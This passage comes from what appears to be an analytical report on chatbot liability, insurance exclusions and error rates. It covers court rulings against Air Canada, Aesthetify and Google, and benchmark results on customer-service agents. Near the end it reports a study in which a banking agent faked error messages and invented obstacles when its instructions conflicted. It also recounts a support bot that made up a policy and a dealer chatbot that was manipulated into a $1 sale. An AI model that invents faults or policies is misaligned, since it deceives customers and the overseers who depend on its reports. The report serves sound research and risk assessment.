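- Air Canada owed them a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- they reasonably relied on the statement
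- relying on it cost them money.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It held that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

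The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never produced the relevant text. The tribunal therefore didn't decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline.

Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal seems to have made two C$10 slips in its addition, both at Moffatt's expense.)

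The tribunal noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, although commentators often treat the Air Canada case as one about AI. The chatbot's reply included a formatted link, and the airline said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Both details would fit a reply that somebody had written in advance, but they would fit other designs too.

Air Canada would probably still have been liable if an employee had approved the reply. The reply would have been just as misleading, and any reviewer who opened the linked page could have seen that it contradicted the reply. Approval might even have helped Moffatt prove negligence.

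The ruling is a weak precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. An employee represented the airline, which offered little evidence, so a better-prepared company might do better. But Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the result as an incremental step, since earlier law had dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools.

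### A clinic's chatbot invents two specialists

A German court has since examined a similar question in much more detail, in a case about Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither is a qualified specialist in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked about this on 3 April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website said that both were specialists in that field, and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", two titles that don't exist in Germany.

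The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the two doctors' titles. It also argued that the chatbot generated its answers from statistical probabilities, so nobody at the company had decided what it would say or could have foreseen it. Almost any company that uses a language model could make a similar defence.

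On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot's replies were Aesthetify's own conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set the limits within which it answered. After the association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and then had it changed. An instruction in the prompt made it answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor), and a filter removed that word from its replies. The false answers stopped, which the judges took as proof that the company had enough control.

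The judges also compared the chatbot with a contract generator from a 2021 case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That program assembled contracts from blocks of text that people had written, much as a template-based chatbot assembles replies. The judges acknowledged that Aesthetify's chatbot might not work this way but saw no important legal difference, because both programs answer each request without human involvement. On this reasoning, a bank is responsible for its chatbot's replies whether staff wrote them in advance or a language model generated them.

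The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. Each culpable breach of the order could cost the company up to €250,000. Aesthetify had already repaired the chatbot, but this did not prevent the order because the company had refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that judges will hold chatbots to the same standards as fixed text. But the Hamm ruling could be overturned, because the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final. It is unclear whether Aesthetify has appealed. If it has, the higher court may not be sympathetic. Pemsel (2026) reports in *Trust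 is not enough* that the Federal Court of Justice recently tightened liability in a case about a retailer and unlawful adverts that Google had placed.

### Does the ruling discourage controls?

After Hamm, a company might perversely conclude that it is safer not to have a filter, because a court could treat one as proof that the company controls its chatbot.

Leaving the filter out would be a mistake. Aesthetify had neither the special instruction nor the filter when its chatbot gave the false answers, and it still lost. The judges cared that the company could add such controls, and any company that runs a chatbot can limit it somehow or switch it off. Without the filter, another false answer would also be more likely.

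The judges said Aesthetify would also have lost under the more lenient rules it wanted them to apply, which make a company liable only if it failed to make reasonable checks. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. It should have expected the question and prepared the chatbot for it before launch, especially since the problem turned out to be easy to fix.

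For the example bank, the equivalent questions would be about refund deadlines, lost cards and disputed payments. The bank would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen them. An approved reply is an easy way to deal with such a question, and probably a better one than Aesthetify's filter. If the filter removes every mention of "Facharzt", the chatbot can't tell a patient which of the clinic's doctors are specialists.

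The judges left open whether a company is also responsible when a customer provokes a false answer with a leading question. A bank customer might write, "Your colleague said the 30 days don't apply to me. Just confirm that, please." If the chatbot confirms it, the bank would have a better argument than Aesthetify had, but it could still lose.

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on 5,000 questions and fixes every error before launch, but the chatbot then gives one customer a false deadline. On the Hamm court's main reasoning, a consumer association could get the same order against this bank as against one that had tested nothing, which is discouraging for careful companies. Testing still benefits the bank because its chatbot makes fewer false statements, and because the bank has a better chance of avoiding a fine if a false statement is repeated.

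### Google's AI Overviews

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich took a similar view of a different kind of system, granting two related publishing companies an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for Google's search results. When somebody searched for one publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "Yes", followed by accusations that the business lured customers into subscriptions and changed its name to avoid recognition.

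The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. One page that it cited as a source didn't mention them at all.

The court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does, and so had to act only after somebody told it about an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have compared the overview with its sources. The court thought it might be reasonable to require such a check only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't checked.

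Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability. German courts haven't settled on that theory. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with a second decision on AI output that took a different approach. Security Management reported that Google has said it will appeal the ruling.

The Munich case is only indirectly relevant to customer service. The publishers were third parties whose reputations had suffered, whereas Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the answer. Google was also summarising other people's web pages, while a bank's chatbot mostly answers from the bank's own documents. Limiting the chatbot to quoting those documents may reduce its mistakes, but the bank can't claim to be only passing on somebody else's statement.

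The ruling matters more to a company whose chatbot summarises outside material. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot uses guests' reviews to answer questions about hotels. If it shows the reviews themselves, the agency may be able to argue that it only hosts other people's opinions. If the chatbot writes, "This hotel often charges guests twice," the hotel could try to sue the agency for making that statement itself. Pre-approval would help little here because new reviews arrive every day.

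### Can a warning protect the company?

All three companies argued, in effect, that people should have known not to rely on the answer, and none succeeded. Air Canada pointed to its linked page. Aesthetify said that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The Hamm judges replied that general experience does not show this, and that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes. They added that the company would hardly have put the chatbot on its website if customers distrusted it.

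Google had the strongest version of the argument because it labelled its summaries as AI and linked to sources. The Munich court accepted that users might be able to check the links and might know that they should. But a person who publishes a false statement is normally liable for it even if readers could find the truth through further research. The court also noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source.

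These rulings leave open whether some disclaimers could work, because none of them tested a prominent, specific warning inside the reply, such as "I can't confirm your refund. Please check the date in the app before you rely on it." Such a warning could make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the answer, which matters in a negligent misrepresentation case. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker because it doesn't identify which sentence to doubt. If a chatbot is meant to tell customers their refund deadline, warning them not to believe the date it gives defeats that purpose.

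### When evidence of care matters

A firm's responsibility for a false statement is separate from its duty to supervise. A brokerage firm with no procedures for supervising its chatbot can break FINRA's rules even if every reply is correct. A firm whose procedures are excellent may satisfy its regulator and still owe money to a customer its chatbot misled. The table shows where approval records, test results and logs can help.

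| Situation | What the court or regulator has to decide | Can evidence of good controls help? |
|---|---|---|
| An order to stop a false statement, as in Hamm | Whether the company made a misleading statement | Very little |
| A fine for breaking that order | Whether the company was at fault | Yes |
| Damages for negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case | Whether the company took reasonable care, among other things | Yes, if the company produces it |
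| Supervision of a brokerage firm | Whether the firm had suitable procedures and followed them | Yes, it is the main issue |

Suppose the example bank's chatbot tells a customer that the deadline for a fee refund is 60 days instead of 30. The customer asks on day 45, and the bank refuses to pay the $95. If the reply was pre-approved, the bank can show who approved it, when, and which version of the policy they used. That record helps the bank if the reviewer was thorough and the error was hard to see, but hurts it if the policy changed in March and nobody had rechecked the reply by September.

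If a language model wrote the reply, the bank cannot show that anyone approved it, but it can produce its tests, automatic checks and response to earlier complaints. None of these three rulings settles how accurate a chatbot must be before a court accepts that the company took reasonable care. Air Canada might have tested that question if it had offered evidence about how it maintained its chatbot. It makes sense for the bank to pay the $95, since a legal argument about its testing programme would cost far more.

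Approval can therefore help a company defend itself in some cases, but it doesn't move responsibility to the reviewer, the software supplier or the chatbot. It can also make a repeated error harder to excuse. If Aesthetify now approved a reply containing one of the forbidden titles, it could hardly argue that it wasn't at fault, whereas it would have some grounds for that argument if a well-tested filter had missed the title.

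### What insurers cover and exclude

A company that is legally responsible for what its chatbot says may find that its insurance no longer covers the loss. For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because nothing in them excluded it, which lawyers call "silent AI". According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), that is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.

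These forms may matter less for ordinary chatbot mistakes than the publicity suggests. A customer who misses a $95 refund has suffered no injury or damage to property, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid even without them. A claim like the one the publishers brought against Google is closer to what the forms exclude.

Errors-and-omissions policies are more relevant because they cover financial losses from mistakes in a company's services. The insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced a very broad AI exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the wording, which includes promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", almost exactly the situation in Moffatt's claim. The exclusion also lists inadequate AI policies, procedures and training, so a company might also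 have no cover for supervising its chatbot badly.

The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) reported in May that some insurers had not adopted the general liability exclusions, but that these were expected to become more standard. By November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. Other policies may still cover some losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests, for example, that cyber or property insurance may cover a business interruption that involves AI.

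Pre-approval could affect whether a chatbot is insured, depending on how the policy defines AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, applies to a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able to create content or responses. Berkley's definition, quoted by the law blog Policyholder Pulse, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. DLA Piper's *Insuring AI* (2026) gives a narrower definition from a Utah AI law, limited to systems that generate "non-scripted" outputs. The table gives a plain reading of each definition, but a court might read them differently.

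| Chatbot | ISO's definition | Berkley's definition | Utah's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with fixed replies | Probably not AI | Probably not AI | Not AI |
| Intent classifier with fixed replies | Arguable | Probably AI | Probably not AI |
| Language model choosing among approved replies | Probably AI | AI | Arguable |
| Language model writing its own replies | AI | AI | AI |

A bank that uses a language model only to choose approved replies could therefore lose its insurance cover, even though no customer ever reads a sentence the model wrote. The model can still create content, and the insurer could argue that a wrong choice "arises out of" the model. A bank with this design should ask for wording closer to Utah's. The law firm Haynes Boone says AI exclusions may be negotiable, and cites a real policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the use of generative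 AI.

Insurers have a reasonable worry, which is that one fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims. But this is even more true of an approved reply. Suppose the bank's approved text gives the wrong refund deadline for three months, 2,000 customers read it each month, and 5% of them lose a $95 refund as a result. The bank would owe

2,000 × 3 × 0.05 × $95 = $28,500

The bill would be $285 if a language model gave the wrong deadline in 1% of its replies, and nothing if the approved reply were correct.

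Some insurers now sell cover for chatbot errors. In May 2025, several insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla that pay damages and legal fees when a customer or other third party sues over an underperforming AI tool, according to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). Insurance Day's *Chaucer launches third-party liability AI risk product* reported that the insurer Chaucer has also launched a product with Armilla that covers hallucinations. Some UK insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, while US insurers still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

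The Armilla policy would have paid in a case like Air Canada's only if the chatbot had performed far below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. Suppose a bank and its insurer expect 95% of replies to be correct. If accuracy falls to 80%, the policy might pay. If accuracy stays at 95% and a wrong reply costs a customer a refund, the bank itself pays for the mistake because the chatbot has performed as expected.

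## How often open-ended chatbots are wrong and what testing can prove

An insurer that covers a chatbot's errors needs to know how often they happen, and so does the bank that runs the chatbot. Suppose 2% of the example bank's replies are wrong, the rate that Bank of America's executives ruled out. Out of 400,000 replies a month,

400,000 × 0.02 = 8,000

would be wrong. Each conversation contains four replies. If errors are independent, so that one wrong reply makes another no more likely, the chance of at least one error in a conversation is

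1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.078

or 7.8%. About 7,800 of the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations would then include a wrong reply.

### What an average error rate hides

Errors in the same conversation usually aren't independent. If the model confuses the customer's gold card with the basic one in its first reply, its other three replies will probably be about the wrong card too. If every reply in each affected conversation were wrong, the 8,000 wrong replies would all fall in 2,000 conversations. A 2% error rate per reply can therefore affect from 2% to 8% of conversations.

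Errors also cluster by topic. If 5% of the bank's replies, or 20,000 a month, were about fees and an outdated fee page made 40% of them wrong, the chatbot would give 8,000 wrong replies about fees each month. Its overall error rate would still be 2% if it made no other mistakes, but customers asking about fees would face a 40% risk of a wrong reply. The bank could prevent thousands of errors by correcting that one page.

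*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 7,000 of the 8,000 wrong replies cost customers nothing, 980 cost them $10 each, and 20 cost them $5,000 each because they miss the deadline for disputing a stolen payment. Those 20 replies account for $100,000 of the $109,800 total loss. If the bank eliminated the 7,000 harmless errors, its error rate would fall from 2% to 0.25%, but customers would lose just as much money. A bank should therefore count serious errors separately.

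### Questions that fall under several policies

Published error rates for chatbots in use can be much higher than 2%. GOV.UK Chat, for instance, gave inaccurate or incomplete answers about 10% of the time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, report on 1,000 real exchanges between users and the chatbots of an unnamed company. Human reviewers marked 17.4% of the replies as wrong, but the rate depended heavily on how many of the company's policies applied to the question:

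| Policies that applied | Exchanges | Wrong replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear policy | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

Nearly half of the questions involved several policies, and these questions accounted for 79% of the errors. The audit covered one company, and Liu and colleagues use it only to motivate their main test, so the 17.4% figure is a poor guide to other chatbots. The difference between the rows is more informative.

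Several policies are harder to follow than one because a single message can require a chatbot to answer one part and refuse another. For example, a customer of the example bank writes, "My husband's card got charged twice at the garden centre. How do I get that back, and what else did he buy there?" The bank lets its chatbot explain how to dispute a charge, but requires an identity check before any discussion of an account and forbids the chatbot to reveal one cardholder's purchases to another. A good reply explains the dispute process, says that the husband will have to verify his identity, and declines to list his purchases.

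For their main test, published in June 2026, Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional companies with a total of 882 policy rules, and wrote 900 questions that each involved at least two rules. They tested nine models as the companies' chatbots. Each model had the company's complete policy list in its instructions, so it didn't have to search for the rules. For every question, the researchers decided in advance what a reply had to provide and avoid, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the replies with those requirements.

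The nine models got 33.1% of the replies wrong. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 27.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 49.3%. Seven of the nine did worst on questions where the chatbot had to do something else first, such as verify the customer's identity. A common mistake was giving out the information before the customer had met the condition.

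Liu and colleagues then split the questions into simpler ones that each involved a single rule, and put these to five of the models. The error rate was about 3%. If a question involves three rules and the chances of breaking them are independent, the expected error rate is

1 − 0.97^3 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. But the same five models got about 31% of the combined questions wrong. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the shortest quarter of the combined questions had nearly the same error rate as the longest. Questions that mentioned several rules with no bearing on one another had an error rate of only 1.3%. The difficulty therefore comes from rules that limit each other, and a bank that tests its refund policy, its identity check and its privacy policy separately could pass all three tests and still have a chatbot that mishandles the garden centre question.

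The researchers designed the questions to expose mistakes, so the 33.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers would get a wrong answer. When they gave a model only the company's policies and asked it to write questions involving several policies at once, two of the chatbots got 4.0% wrong. On questions from the full method, the same two got 31.9% wrong. The choice of test questions changed the error rate by a factor of eight, so a software supplier's accuracy figure may also depend heavily on the questions used.

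On 200 replies that people had also labelled, the automatic judge missed 30% of the wrong ones and marked 5% of the correct ones as wrong. If it made mistakes at the same rates throughout the test, the true share of wrong replies was about 44%. Liu and colleagues caution that their figures aren't equivalent to human judgements, and that the invented companies had no account records, software tools or unwritten policies. They also asked the public chatbots of three American cities 30 questions each. The chatbots got 44 of the 90 wrong, but those questions were just as carefully chosen.

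### Right result, wrong procedure

A chatbot can also do what the customer asked but leave out something the law requires. In one task in *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a cash machine gave a customer $60 but debited $100, and the agent has to file a dispute. The bank also wants the customer to confirm the error in writing, so US law requires it to tell them this and give them the address to write to. A customer who isn't told may wait longer for the money, because a bank that doesn't receive written confirmation in time need not provide a temporary refund while it investigates.

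The test, published in October 2026, has 120 such tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The researchers turned US regulations into 53 rule cards, each linking a legal requirement to the evidence that should appear in the conversation. The agents dealt with a customer played by a language model. Afterwards, one check compared the business records with the correct result. Another tested for breaches of procedure, using fixed rules for things like the order of steps and a language model for wording.

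| Model | Right result | Right result and right procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but they also passed the procedure check in only 13.8%. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right result and only 5.7% also passed the procedure check. A bank that checked only whether its chatbot had filed disputes correctly would have missed most of the failed runs.

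A single missed requirement, however minor, fails the run, so scores this low don't mean that the agents ignored the procedures. An agent that met each of a task's ten requirements 80% of the time would meet all ten only about 11% of the time. That agent would serve customers better than its score suggests, though a regulator might still object to each omission.

Most of the failures depend on a language model's judgement, since it was the only check that rejected 329 of the 466 runs with the right result but the wrong procedure. An expert who reviewed 120 conversations agreed with this judge on 88% of them. The published percentages imply that the judge passed 33 of these conversations and the expert only 27, so the judge doesn't seem to have been too strict. But the researchers had used the same conversations to develop the judge, so the agreement is higher than it would be on new ones.

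Yu and colleagues say that the test doesn't establish whether a real chatbot complies with the law. They interpreted the regulations themselves and had software engineers review the rule cards. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026. The two scores can rank models differently, and this is the finding I expect to last. DeepSeek-V4-flash reached the right result more often than GPT-5.4 but followed the procedure less often.

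Software can guarantee some of the steps. In the main test, it submitted each request only after the customer had confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 had to get the confirmation and submit the request itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of that fall came from the checks on the submission, and the score without them was 18.3%. The software therefore ensured that the customer confirmed the details, but it made little difference to how often the agent left out a disclosure.

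### Getting the same task right every time

A bank also needs its chatbot to treat customers with the same problem alike. τ-bench, a family of tests in which agents serve simulated customers, measures this with pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts is *p*^*k*, and pass^k is the average of *p*^*k* over all the tasks.

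Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. One has a 50% chance on every task, so its pass^4, the chance that it succeeds in all four attempts at a task, is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The other always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest, so its pass^4 is 50%. The second agent is far more useful to a bank because the bank can give it the tasks it always completes and send the others to employees.

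The hardest version for customer service is the simulated bank that Shi and colleagues built. Its 97 tasks each require an average of 9.5 software actions and information from 18.6 documents. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of them on the first attempt. Finding the right documents was only part of the problem, because no model completed more than 39.7% of the tasks even when the researchers gave it the documents it needed.

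Shi and colleagues later reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks at the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 20.6%, up from 9.3% for GPT-5.2. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its pass^4 would have been only about 2% (0.374^4). The actual figure is much higher because GPT-5.5 completes some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The highest first-attempt scores are now about 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. It doesn't give a pass^k for any of them. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the test under legacy evaluations.

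Models score higher on easier tasks. Shi and colleagues say that leading models routinely complete more than 80% of τ-bench's airline, shop and telecoms tasks at the first attempt. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1, by then an old model, led the airline ranking in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* with 80.0%.

Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a cleaned version of the original airline test that keeps only 26 of its 50 tasks. The others had problems such as unclear instructions, wrong answer keys, or answer keys that broke the airline's policy, for example by including cancellations it didn't allow. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the cleaned ones, according to Princeton HAL's *Provider*. A bank's own test file will contain mistakes too, so somebody should check the expected answer before counting a failure against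 the chatbot.

Whether more capable models are also more consistent is disputed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. More recent results are a little more encouraging. On the cleaned airline tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% for accuracy and 0.81 for consistency, where 1 is perfect, compared with 71.8% and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 also improved its pass^4 on the banking tasks proportionally more than its first-attempt score, but it still failed at least one of four attempts on about 79% of those tasks.

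### When no reply can satisfy every instruction

Every question in Liu and colleagues' test had a correct answer, but a company can give its chatbot instructions that no honest reply can satisfy in some situations. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to help with every billing question, never send a customer to another department and never discuss its own restrictions. If the billing system goes down, any honest reply breaks one of these rules.

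Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, found that a model in this position may invent an obstacle. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, first noticed the problem when a banking agent under test responded to a user's threat with fake error messages, then carried on as normal once the user moved on. In later experiments, agents blamed audit restrictions, slow transfers between systems and other faults that appeared nowhere in their instructions. This happened in six of eight long sessions, though only once in one of the six.

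Hallucinations are particularly awkward when a chatbot invents a fault in the bank's systems. The customer will probably wait and try again later, when they should have phoned. The bank's engineers may look for an outage that never happened. A reviewer who reads the conversation afterwards may miss the error, because banks' systems do go down.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and say that newer models may behave better. They deliberately made the conflicts severe, and their sessions were longer than most customers' conversations. In a few single trials, the model kept inventing faults even after it received the correct information, but the researchers want others to repeat this result before anyone relies on it.

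The problem is fairly easy to fix. When the model had another way to respond, it used that instead of inventing a fault, although sometimes this meant revealing data it was supposed to protect. A bank should therefore always allow its chatbot to say "I can't do that here" and offer a handoff, whatever its other instructions. The bank can also use software to check any fault the chatbot mentions against the real status of its systems.

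### What public failures can show

Failures that reach the news show what can go wrong. In April 2025, some users of the programming tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. An AI support agent that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy, and the cause was a technical fault. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions before the company corrected the mistake. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which garbled a real policy, this one made up a policy to explain a fault. A bank could test for that by asking its chatbot about problems that none of the bank's documents explain.

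The news site The Markup reported in March 2024 that New York City's chatbot for business owners had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal in the city. These answers were most likely to harm workers and tenants, who hadn't seen the conversations and so couldn't complain about them. A company that relies on complaints to find errors will tend to miss ones like these.

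In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website manipulated its chatbot into agreeing to sell a new SUV for a dollar. A test made up of ordinary questions would have missed this weakness, because no ordinary customer would have had that conversation by accident.

These stories can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. Journalists and social media users pick out outrageous or funny replies and rarely share correct ones. Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many replies were correct.

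### How many tests does a bank need?

Suppose the example bank wants to show that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is wrong, which would still allow up to 400 wrong replies a month. It tests *n* replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The bank needs enough tests that a chatbot with an error rate of one in 1,000 would get through without an error only 5% of the time. A worse chatbot would then do so even less often. That gives

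(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 tests without an error. This is an example of the rule of three. After *n* independent tests with no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 known jailbreak attempts in its pilots. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/508, or about one in 170. A bank needs only 150 error-free tests to show an error rate below 2%, but about 120,000 to show that its chatbot sends fewer than ten wrong replies a month.

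A good chatbot can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the rate the bank allows, the chance of 3,000 replies without an error is only about 22%. The bank can instead plan a larger test that allows one error, which takes about 4,750 replies to support the same conclusion. If the bank finds an error and fixes it, it can't then count the original 3,000 tests as clean. The fix changes the chatbot and was designed around the question that failed, so the bank needs to test again with new questions.

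### Why 3,000 tests may be worth far fewer

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the bank writes 30 questions and has a model reword each of them 100 times. That makes 3,000 tests, but a chatbot that understands the refund policy will probably get nearly all 100 versions of the refund question right. Statisticians adjust for this with a number ρ that is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For groups of *m* tests, the effective number of tests is

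*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the bank's 3,000 tests are worth

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

independent ones. The rule of three then shows only that the error rate is below about 5%. Rewording is still a good way to find out whether the chatbot is sensitive to phrasing, but it is a poor substitute for more questions.

The formula also holds only if the bank recognises every error. If the judge misses 30% of wrong replies, as Gemini 3 Flash did in Liu and colleagues' check, 3,000 tests with no reported errors show only that the error rate is below about one in 700. The bank would need about 4,300 such tests to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

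A good overall result can hide a bad one on a particular topic. If the bank draws 3,000 questions at random from its logs and 5% are about fees, it has tested only 150 fee questions. Even if the chatbot gets them all right, its error rate on fees could be as high as 2%. The card-swap error, which affects one reply in 10,000, has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 random tests. The bank should test extra questions on topics where mistakes are expensive and report those results separately, because simply pooling them with the rest would produce a sample that no longer resembles ordinary traffic.

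### When the chatbot changes after the test

The 3,000 tests support a conclusion only about the chatbot the bank tested and questions like those in the tests. If the bank replaces the model, the old results are a reason for optimism about the new one, but the 95% figure no longer applies. An improved model will probably make fewer errors overall, but it may make some that the old one didn't.

The same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Many companies rent models from hosting firms, which may store a model's numbers less precisely or limit the length of its answers to save time and money, and which also introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six freely available models with copies the company ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions scored significantly worse. A bank should test the version its customers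 will use, and test again if it changes hosting firms.

Changes to the rest of the system can also cause failures. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore when a customer asked it to and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was. The company blamed an error after a system update. Adding documents can cause errors that are harder to notice. If the bank adds a page about a new travel card, the search may start to retrieve it for questions about the old card, and the chatbot may get questions wrong in December that it answered correctly in November.

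Test results can become outdated when customers' questions change, even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose the bank tests with questions from personal customers and then opens the chatbot to small businesses, which ask about payroll, overdrafts and who may sign for an account. The earlier results provide little evidence of how well the chatbot answers those questions. A data breach could cause the same problem overnight, as worried customers ask questions that hardly anyone had asked before.

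Random tests can't show how often a chatbot will make errors when someone is trying to cause them. If only one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot promise a refund it shouldn't, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a person who finds that phrasing can use it every time and post it online. The bank therefore needs testers who deliberately attack the chatbot, and a refund system that checks the customer's account whatever the chatbot has promised.

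## How many errors approval prevents and how many questions it leaves unanswered

A bank whose chatbot sends only approved replies doesn't need thousands of tests to find out what the chatbot might write. But customers can still get a wrong answer, or none. A reviewer may approve a false reply, a true reply may become false when the bank changes a policy, the chatbot may pick the wrong reply, or no approved reply may fit the question.

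Suppose each of the example bank's 100,000 monthly conversations contains one main question, and the approved set covers 85% of these questions. When the set holds the right reply, the chatbot picks it 90% of the time. When the set doesn't hold the right reply, the chatbot detects this 80% of the time. Of the correctly picked replies, 1% were false from the start and 2% have gone out of date.

| What the customer gets | Questions a month |
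|---|---|
| A correct answer | 74,205 |
| The right reply, but it was false from the start | 765 |
| The right reply, but it is out of date | 1,530 |
| The wrong approved reply | 11,500 |
| No answer | 12,000 |

These percentages are hypothetical, though the two for picking replies are close to what some models scored in Dialpad's tests. At these rates, a perfect reviewer would help only 765 customers a month. The bank would help far more customers by improving how the chatbot picks replies and by writing the missing replies.

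### What FINRA found in approved text

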